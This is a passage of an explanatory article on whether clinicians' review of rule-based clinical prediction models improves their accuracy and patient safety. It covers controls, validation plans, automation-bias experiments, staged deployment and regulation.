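Digitale and colleagues also point out that the AUC dropped less between the two units after the repair, by 0.013 to 0.017 instead of 0.026. A smaller drop can be misleading, because a model can achieve it by scoring lower in the first unit. A model that guesses at random, for example, has an AUC of 0.5 in both units and therefore no drop. For the version with 11 rules deleted, two thirds of the improvement on this measure came from the lower AUC in the first unit.

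The intervals may be too narrow. The researchers resampled the test data 2,000 times but don't specify in the main text whether they drew whole patients or single four-hour periods. Drawing single periods would understate the uncertainty. The three intervals that exclude zero start at 0.002 or less, so slightly wider intervals might include zero.

Even a correct repair could have changed the overall AUC only slightly. The most discordant rule applies only to the period that ends 12 hours after intubation, and an intubation in this study lasted 39 periods on average, so the rule covers less than 3% of all periods. Deleting it may have considerably improved the predictions for those periods, but an average over all patients can't show this.

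### Liver failure: three small losses

Ge and colleagues randomly divided their liver transplant patients into 841 for training, 255 for choosing the models' settings and 288 for testing. For all three outcomes, the model had a slightly lower AUC after they removed the most discordant quarter of the rules:

| Outcome | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 0.719 | 0.707 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.707 | 0.678 |
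| Readmission within 90 days | 0.564 | 0.557 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Ge and colleagues think the most likely reason for the lack of improvement is that all three groups of patients came from the same database. They may be right, but the losses would look the same if the specialists had removed sound rules. The study included no patients from outside that database, so it could not test which explanation is correct.

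The test was also too small to detect a modest gain like the one in the child extubation study. About 31 of the test patients died within a year, and the 95% interval for the change in AUC ran from a loss of 0.052 to a gain of 0.027.

### Instability alerts: a clearer gain with several possible causes

Wang and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity (the share of events the system predicted) and precision (the share of its alerts that were correct):

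F1 = 2 × sensitivity × precision / (sensitivity + precision)

The score is high only if the system predicts a large share of events and most of its alerts are correct. On the Boston patients, the final system predicted 41% of events and about 74% of its alerts were correct, which gives a score of 0.53. The score weights missed events and false alarms equally, although in intensive care a missed event may be much worse.

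| Stage | Guangzhou test patients | Boston patients |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.48 | 0.46 at the default cut-off, 0.48 at the cut-off chosen for the best F1 |
| 389 rules after the lasso | 0.52 | Not reported |
| 180 rules after expert review and new thresholds | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Wang and colleagues ran the most demanding external test in the four studies. They developed their system in China and tested it on American patients from at least ten years earlier. The final rules kept most of their performance on these patients and did better than the forest.

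The clinicians' share of the gain is unclear. Half of the improvement in Guangzhou came from the lasso. The 389 unreviewed rules have no score for Boston, so the lasso might also account for much of the gain there. The new search for thresholds might have improved the unreviewed rules as well.

Wang and colleagues did isolate the contribution of two vital signs. When they left out breathing rate and blood oxygen, the F1 score on the Boston patients fell from 0.53 to 0.33. They could have isolated the experts' contribution in the same way, by running the threshold search on the 389 unreviewed rules and testing the result in Boston.

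Tuning the forest's settings on the Guangzhou test patients favoured the forest most directly, so it probably doesn't explain the rise from 0.48 to 0.56. The paper's main text describes choosing the forest's cut-offs on the test patients, but a figure caption describes choosing them on the training patients.

The comparison also depends on which model the rules are tested against. At a third cut-off, the forest scored only 0.20 in Boston. Wang and colleagues had chosen this cut-off to maximise the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (specificity is the share of non-events that set off no alert). When events are rare, the index is usually highest at a low cut-off that produces many alerts, yet the forest predicted only 281 of the 2,529 events. This result is puzzling and makes a poor benchmark. XGBoost, which ranked patients better than the forest, was tested only at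 the default cut-off of 50%, while the rules used the best thresholds found by a search.

### Other recent projects

Newer projects have clinicians review models, but they add little evidence on whether the review improves prediction. In *Designing an explainable algorithm based on XGBoost and genetic algorithm*, Abkar, Mehrabi and colleagues (2026) used the records of 1,278 patients from one Iranian hospital to derive rules for deciding which COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. A program reduced 400 candidate rules to 80, and ten physicians approved 40 of those 80. The study's headline AUC of 0.85 is for a separate XGBoost model that the rules serve to explain, so the physicians' choices had no effect on that figure.

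*Human AI Co-Design Refines Clinical Prediction Models* describes HACHI, a 2026 framework in which an AI system suggests concepts from clinical notes and clinicians review them repeatedly. Its developers applied it to brain injuries in children and kidney injury after surgery. The reviews exposed vague definitions, differences between hospitals and data leakage, where a model learns from information it would not have when making a prediction. These findings are useful, but HACHI doesn't rank rules or measure disagreement, so it doesn't replicate expert-augmented machine learning.

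### Controls that would isolate the clinicians' contribution

If a repaired model beats the original, the clinicians may have picked out the faulty rules. But almost any simpler model might also have done better in a new place. Four controls can separate these explanations:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Reported in the four studies? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the same number of rules at random | Any smaller set of rules would have done as well | No |
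| Shuffle the penalties among the rules | Any uneven penalty would have done as well | No |
| Refit all the rules with an ordinary penalty | More or different shrinkage produced the gain | Partly, by Gennatas and colleagues |
| Delete the rules whose risk changes at a second site | Data from the second site would have been enough without clinicians | No |

For the first control, the analyst deletes the same number of rules at random, refits the model, tests it, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If 300 of the 1,000 random deletions raise the AUC as much as the clinicians' choice did, that choice was not clearly better than a random one. The random rules should have weights and subgroup sizes similar to those of the disputed ones, since deleting a rule with almost no weight changes almost nothing. In the child extubation study, checking the version with one rule deleted would take only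 45 more models, each omitting one of the other rules.

Shuffling tests the soft penalty by keeping the calculated penalties and randomly assigning each one to a different rule. This removes only the clinicians' information and leaves the overall amount of shrinkage the same at the start. Shuffling the clinicians' ratings and recalculating the rank gaps would be a worse test, because random ratings agree with the data less often than real ones, so the gaps and the total penalty would grow.

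The third control needs the same care. Gennatas and colleagues' soft penalty did better on the recoded and later records when its expert term, γ, was above zero, but raising γ also increases the total penalty. If the average multiplier is 3, the rules are penalised about three times as heavily as in a ridge model with the same λ. The fair comparison is with the ridge model that has the best λ for the new source, and the paper's text doesn't state whether the expert version beat it. Gennatas and colleagues maintain that their method is more than another form of regularisation (shrinking weights to prevent overfitting). The expert term gave no advantage when they trained and tested on the same database, which supports their claim, but random deletions would test it more directly.

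The fourth control matters because a careful test needs data from a second hospital anyway. In the child extubation study, for example, a simple program could have used the second unit's data to flag the zero-risk rule without a survey. To justify 25 people's time, the survey should find faults that such a program misses.

A genetics study shows why these controls are needed. *Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) examined neural networks whose connections follow biological pathways, which are groups of genes known to work together. The networks' designers had credited this biological knowledge with better predictions. Caranzano and colleagues replaced the real connections with the same number of random ones and ran each version 20 times. The random versions did as well in 12 of 15 models and better in the other three, so the benefit seems to have come from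 having fewer connections.

The random networks also produced findings that looked medically sensible. Among the 100 most important features in one of the models, 21 were related to tumours in the version with real pathways and 20 in the random version. So plausible rules at the top of a repaired model don't show that it learned from clinicians. But the comparison is a limited guide to clinical rules, because pathway lists are general knowledge that nobody had checked against the data in question, whereas clinicians judge specific subgroups and can expose a specific coding fault.

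A good control study would also test what happens when the advice is wrong. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model's ratings to help select the variables in a prediction model. In simulations, the method clearly beat its competitors when the ratings were accurate, and it remained robust when they were uninformative or misleading. With clinicians' ratings, shuffled penalties would simulate uninformative advice. To simulate misleading advice, the analyst could give the largest penalties to the rules with the smallest gaps.

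### A test plan

The three sources of data for training, tuning and testing should ideally be different institutions, as Gennatas and colleagues recommend, and preferably use different record systems. The plan could run as follows:

1. Derive the rules at hospital A, and survey clinicians who don't work at the other hospitals.
2. Use hospital B to choose the threshold or penalty. Tune the original model and the controls there with the same effort.
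3. Write down the final versions, the main measure and the smallest improvement that would matter. Nobody should change them after this.
4. Test every version once on hospital C.
5. Report the difference between the repaired model and each of the others, with intervals from resampling whole patients, as Wang and colleagues did.
6. Report the results for patients covered by the repaired rules separately.

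With more than three hospitals, the analyst can leave out each one in turn, develop the model on the rest and test it on the hospital left out. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) discusses this approach, called internal–external validation. It shows whether a gain appears at every hospital or depends on one unusual hospital. If data from a second hospital are also used to choose the penalty, the hospital left out has to be a different one.

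The size of the final test set determines how precisely the analyst can measure performance. In the child extubation study, 201 successful extubations gave an interval of about 0.0055 on either side of the estimate. Halving that width would take roughly four times as many patients. The choice of raters also adds uncertainty, which the analyst can estimate by building one repaired model from each half of the panel. If only one of these models predicts better than the original, the gain may depend on who answered the survey.

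Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, recommend reporting AUC with a calibration plot, net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. Calibration matters because a repair can change the predicted risks without changing how patients are ranked. If a repair halved every predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same, but a patient with a true risk of 20% would appear to have a risk of 10%. Penalties pull predictions towards the average, so a repaired model may rank patients well and still underestimate the risk of the sickest.

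Net benefit measures whether acting on the predictions does more good than harm:

net benefit = true positives / patients − (false positives / patients) × t / (1 − t)

Here *t* is the predicted risk at which staff would act. If they act at 20%, then *t* / (1 − *t*) is 0.25, so four false alarms cancel out one correct warning. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, the original model gives 60 correct warnings and 200 false alarms, and the repaired model gives 58 and 150. The net benefit rises from 0.010 to about 0.021, even though the repaired model misses two more patients. A decision curve repeats the calculation for a range of thresholds, because hospitals differ in how many false alarms they will accept.

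The most direct test of a repair is how well the model predicts outcomes for patients covered by the repaired rules. Suppose a disputed rule covers 400 patients at hospital C, of whom 80 (20%) died. The original model predicts an average risk of 8% for them and the repaired model 17%. The 95% interval for the observed mortality is about 16% to 24%, so 17% is compatible with the data and 8% is not. If these patients make up 2% of the test set, the overall AUC may barely change. The analyst should also check the other 98%, because refitting the weights changes their predictions too.

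Some rules, like the asthma rule, reflect the effect of treatment. If hospital C treats the patients they cover the same way, this comparison can't confirm the repairs to those rules. The plan should therefore list these rules in advance and state the reason for each repair.

Readers of a published study can check for many of these weaknesses with *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for assessing the quality, risk of bias and applicability of prediction models. For an expert-augmented model, readers should also check what it was compared with. If the analysts tuned the original model less carefully, or fitted it with a different kind of regression, the expert-augmented model can predict better even when the clinicians' review contributed nothing.

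## Judging whether patients are safer

Better predictions don't necessarily make patients safer. The adult mortality, child extubation and instability alert studies all used past records, and none tried its model on a ward, so they can't show whether staff would have acted on the predictions or whether acting would have helped. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes in real use.

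### Missed events, false alarms and warning time

The instability alert study gives the most to work with, because Wang and colleagues reported how early the alerts came as well as how many were correct. This table compares the repaired rules with the random forest, at its best cut-off for F1, on the Boston patients:

| | Repaired rules | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Events predicted, out of 2,529 | 1,045 (41%) | 1,109 (44%) |
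| Median warning | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Middle half of warnings | 5–23 minutes | 17–89 minutes |
| Share of alerts that were correct | About 74% | About 53% |

The 53% is calculated from the forest's F1 score and the share of events it predicted. Out of every 100 alerts, the forest gave about 47 false alarms and the rules about 26. But the rules missed 64 more events than the forest did and typically gave half as much warning.

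How much the warning time matters depends on what staff need to do. If they need 30 minutes to call a doctor, prepare a drug and see it work, the rules gave enough warning for fewer than a quarter of the events they predicted, or at most about 260 (10% of all events). The forest gave enough warning for more than half of the events it predicted, or at least 555 (22% of all events). If five minutes is enough, the two systems are much closer. Wang and colleagues argue that short warnings can still be useful, and point to the Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns of low blood pressure 5 to 15 minutes ahead. But that index is used mainly during surgery, when an anaesthetist is already beside the patient.

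The rules gave 0.049 alerts per patient-hour, or about one an hour in a full 20-bed unit. This figure may overstate the interruptions, because each minute of a continuing alert may have been counted separately. Over the 386,282 monitored hours, the rate amounts to about 18,900 alerts, of which some 14,000 were correct, or 13 for each predicted event. That is too many to be separate warnings within a typical 20 minutes, but about what minute-by-minute counting would produce. The main text gives no alert rate for the forest, so its workload is hard to compare with that of the rules.

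The average also combines very different results for different types of event. The rules predicted 221 of the 361 events in which only blood oxygen fell (61%), but 732 of the 2,046 in which only blood pressure fell (36%). This is surprising because every rule uses heart rate and blood pressure.

An alert is most valuable when staff haven't already noticed the problem. About a third of the Boston events had no recorded treatment, although experts judged that treatment was warranted. The main text doesn't show how many of these the rules predicted.

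### Why cautious experts miss events

The experts who revised the rules saw only cases with an alert, so they could see a rule's false alarms but not the events it had missed. The natural response to a false alarm is to add a condition to the rule, which can also remove correct alerts.

In an invented example, a rule gives 50 alerts, of which 35 are correct. Experts add a condition that removes 12 false alarms and 8 correct alerts. The share of correct alerts rises from 70% to 90%, but eight patients lose their warning unless another rule covers them.

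Wang and colleagues suggest that such caution may make clinicians more willing to accept the system. This aim is reasonable because staff who hear too many false alarms stop responding. The oncologists in *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* also suggested tighter conditions, although the learned rules already missed about four in five critical diary entries.

To counter this tendency, the analyst can show reviewers a sample of missed events with the vital signs that preceded them and ask what should have set off an alert. The analyst should also report how many correct and false alerts each edit removes. Before the review begins, the unit can decide how many false alerts it would accept to catch one more event.

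### Whether clinicians notice faulty advice

A hospital may hope that its doctors will ignore any bad predictions that survive the review. Experiments give this hope only partial support.

In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. They were right 73% of the time without help. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points when they saw an ordinary AI model's predictions, and fell by about 11 points when they saw a deliberately biased model's predictions. Some clinicians also saw images that highlighted what the model had used. Among these clinicians, the biased model lowered accuracy by about 9 points, but the 2-point difference could have been due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlighting showed that the model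 relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

The same team then tested whether it helps to hide the faulty predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for similar cases:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
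|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the model hid a prediction, the clinician saw a message saying the decision was theirs. Hiding predictions this way stopped the unnecessary treatment but not the missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

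This matters for one of the repairs described earlier, which withholds the prediction for asthmatic patients and refers them to a doctor. Withholding the prediction is still safer than falsely reporting a low risk, but doctors may not treat these patients as they would without a model. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, although the two groups also differed in age and profession.

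Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. When its suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

Doctors did much better in the simulation by Festor and colleagues, who put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors stopped 83% of unsafe drug and fluid recommendations, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a second opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. However, the unsafe doses were extreme and the doctors were under no time pressure. They had also chosen their own doses before seeing the advice,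 and the researchers asked them directly whether they would stop it.

Doctors can also improve on poor advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians difficult written cases. Always following an AI model's recommended treatment would have been optimal in 32% of decisions. Physicians who saw the recommendations chose optimally in 56% of decisions, compared with 47% for physicians without advice, but this difference was not statistically significant. When the recommendation was poor, many chose a slightly different dose, which was often better.

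The most likely reason these results differ is that some errors were more obvious than others. A mistaken diagnosis of pneumonia can look reasonable in a way that a huge dose does not. Clinicians who review rules remove the ones that look wrong, so most of the remaining faults will look plausible. Bedside staff will probably catch a far smaller share of these than the 83% caught in the simulation.

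Staff can also trust a model too little, and repairing it does no good if nobody uses it. In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, the transplant staff's risk estimates improved after they saw the algorithm's prediction, but were still less accurate than the prediction because the staff gave it so little weight.

### Whether it helps to see the rule

A readable rule lets staff see why an alert appeared. Seeing the reason can increase their trust without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

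The most relevant experiments used if-then explanations, though with lay people. van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked participants to imagine they had diabetes and were getting advice about insulin. Those who saw rules could more often name the factor behind the advice and felt they understood the system better, but they were no better at predicting its advice in new situations. In a second experiment, the advice was wrong a third of the time. People who saw rules followed the advice more often than those who saw no explanation, but did not make significantly more correct decisions. Each group had only about 15 people, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit.

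Clinicians gain little from other kinds of explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The second increase was not statistically significant. In the mock ward, eye-tracking showed that doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't look more at the explanations, and didn't go back to the patient's chart to investigate.

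Persuasive text can lead clinicians to trust wrong advice. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that written explanations led clinical experts to rely far too much on AI advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered questions alone and then with a language model. When a physician was right and the model wrong, the physician resisted the model's answer 92% of the time if it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. Citations also raised acceptance of correct advice from 34% to 77%.

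*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study outside medicine, suggests why. The explanations in that study described how the system had reached its advice but added no evidence about the case itself.

Clinical rules may do slightly better, because staff can compare the conditions with the patient in front of them. A doctor who reads "coma score below 8" beside a sedated patient can see that the score means little. A doctor who reads the asthma rule has no such clue, because the patient really does have asthma. Showing the rule may therefore help staff spot a miscoded value, but probably not a treatment effect. A hospital can test this in simulated cases with known errors by comparing staff who see the rule with staff who see only the alert. The test should also include a label such as "approved by clinicians", which might increase trust further.

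### Why reviewing rules and catching errors are different tasks

Skill at rating rules in a survey doesn't guarantee skill at judging patients at the bedside. Clinicians taking the survey have no patient waiting and haven't seen the model's answer, and the analyst averages their ratings. At the bedside, one clinician has to judge one patient, often between interruptions, with the model's prediction already on the screen.

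Doctors also rarely discover a wrong risk estimate by treating patients. Suppose a model gives a group of patients an 8% risk of death when the true risk is 20%. A doctor who treats five of them has a 33% chance of seeing all five survive. Even one death would not be surprising, because if the true risk were 8%, the chance of at least one death would still be 34%. An analyst with the records of 400 such patients would easily see the error.

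Bedside staff can notice problems with a single patient's data, such as a loose sensor or a result that belongs to somebody else. No review of the rules could reveal these, so a hospital needs bedside checks as well as rule reviews.

### From silent running to a controlled trial

A hospital can limit the risk by introducing the model in stages.

In **silent running**, the team connects the model to live records but shows its output to nobody involved in care. This reveals problems that past records can hide, such as a blood result with a 6 a.m. timestamp that may not reach the model until 7. The team can also measure the local alert rate, the warning times, and how many alerts come after staff have already started treatment. They can run the original model silently alongside the repaired one to compare them directly without exposing patients to rules known to be faulty. Because staff don't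 see the output, silent running can't show how they will respond to it.

**Limited use.** One unit then uses the model under close supervision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of AI in medical imaging, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision. The team can then count the correct decisions that became wrong and the errors that the model helped to correct. Asking for an initial decision takes time and may make clinicians more careful, so the unit could ask for one only in a random sample of patients. Clinicians who didn't develop the model should review every serious harm, including harm to patients for whom the model gave no alert. The hospital should decide beforehand what would make it switch the model off.

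In a **controlled trial**, some wards or hospitals, chosen at random, use the repaired model while the others continue with usual care. Randomising individual patients is simpler, but staff may apply what they learn from one patient's alerts to patients in the usual-care group. Trials that measure deaths have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 12% to 10%, a trial needs about 3,800 patients in each group, and more if it randomises whole wards. The trial would show whether the repaired model helps patients, but not how much the clinicians' review contributed, because neither group would use the original model.

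### Outcomes to measure

| Outcome | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Deaths and serious complications | Whether patients do better overall |
| Time with dangerously low blood pressure or blood oxygen | An effect that a smaller trial can detect |
| Drugs and fluids given after false alarms | Harm from unnecessary treatment |
| Time to treatment when there was no alert | Whether staff take silence as reassurance |
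| Interruptions per shift and ignored alerts | Whether the workload is acceptable |
| Each of these among patients covered by repaired rules | Harm that the average hides |

How long patients wait for treatment when there is no alert is especially important for the instability system, because it gives no warning of 59% of events. If nurses check patients less often because the monitor is quiet, the system could harm more patients than it helps.

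Some outcomes need to be judged together. Digitale and colleagues note that removing a child's breathing tube too early can lead to a longer stay in intensive care, while removing it too late exposes the child to lung injury, pneumonia and delirium. If a trial counted only days on the ventilator, a model that recommended removing tubes too soon would score well.

Results for subgroups can differ sharply from the average. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues used the records of 6,928 sepsis patients to estimate how well the model's recommendations would have worked. Overall, the recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the doctors' original decisions. This advantage was significantly smaller among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, and may have been reversed.

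A trial should therefore list in advance the subgroups of patients covered by each repaired rule. Most of these subgroups will be too small for a firm answer. If a rule covers 2% of the 7,600 patients in the trial above, each arm has about 76 of them. At 20% mortality, about 15 would die in each arm, too few to rule out a substantial increase in deaths. Hospitals can combine their data on these patients, and clinicians can review each death.

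### Reporting guidance and regulation

Several reporting guidelines cover different stages of this work. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is for studies that develop or test a prediction model, and DECIDE-AI (2022) is for early use with real patients. SPIRIT-AI (2020) covers trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI (2020) covers trial results. The CONSORT-AI checklist includes the version of the system, how its output contributed to decisions, and any analysis of its errors. Researchers testing an edited rule model should also publish the record of repairs, because a version number doesn't show which rules clinicians changed.

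US federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The experiments described above suggest that seeing the basis is a weak safeguard. The exemption also excludes software that analyses signals from monitoring equipment, so the instability alert system would very probably count as a device. If a change to a device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the change is covered by a predetermined change control plan. The FDA authorises such a plan in advance, and it describes the planned changes and how the manufacturer will test them. A plan could allow new thresholds within fixed limits, but one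 that let clinicians rewrite rules freely would be much harder to write.

In the European Union, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by an independent body under the Medical Device Regulation, and significant changes go back to that body. The AI Act treats AI in such devices as high-risk and requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, broadly a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. Developers must also make the people who oversee a system aware of the danger of relying on it too much. These duties were originally due to start in August 2027 for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year, so the date may have changed.

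A hospital that edits a system it has bought should talk to the manufacturer first. A substantial change can make the hospital legally responsible as the provider of the modified system.

### When to repeat the clinicians' review

A review applies to one set of rules, one way of recording data and one period of medical practice. The following changes call for a new one:

- The hospital changes its record software, a laboratory method or the way staff enter a score.
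- A new treatment or admission policy alters the care of patients covered by a rule.
- The model moves to another hospital, or the mix of patients changes.
- Analysts relearn the model, or change a rule's conditions or thresholds.
- A serious harm raises doubts about a rule.
- A rule's observed risk moves outside the range that chance would explain.

The last of these needs regular monitoring. Suppose the repaired model predicts a 17% risk of death for a subgroup of 400 patients a year. If the prediction is right, about 68 patients will die, and the number will usually fall between 53 and 83. If 95 die, the team should investigate. Clinicians don't have to rate every rule again each time. The analyst can recalculate the risks for all the subgroups and send clinicians only the rules whose patients or risks have changed, along with a few unchanged ones as a check.

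A model in use can also create the kind of fault that the review was meant to find, like the one in the asthma rule, because its own alerts change patients' outcomes. Suppose patients who meet a rule have a 20% risk of death, and prompt treatment after each alert reduces it to 8%. If an analyst retrains the model on the new records, these patients will seem fairly safe because the effect of the alerts is hidden. The new model may then stop giving the alert, and the risk will rise again.

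To prevent this, the hospital should record every alert and how staff responded, and keep the records from before the model was introduced. An analyst can then compare the new risks with those of similar patients who had no alerts. The raters for the next review should come from hospitals that don't use the model, because staff who have worked with its predictions for a year can no longer judge its rules independently.
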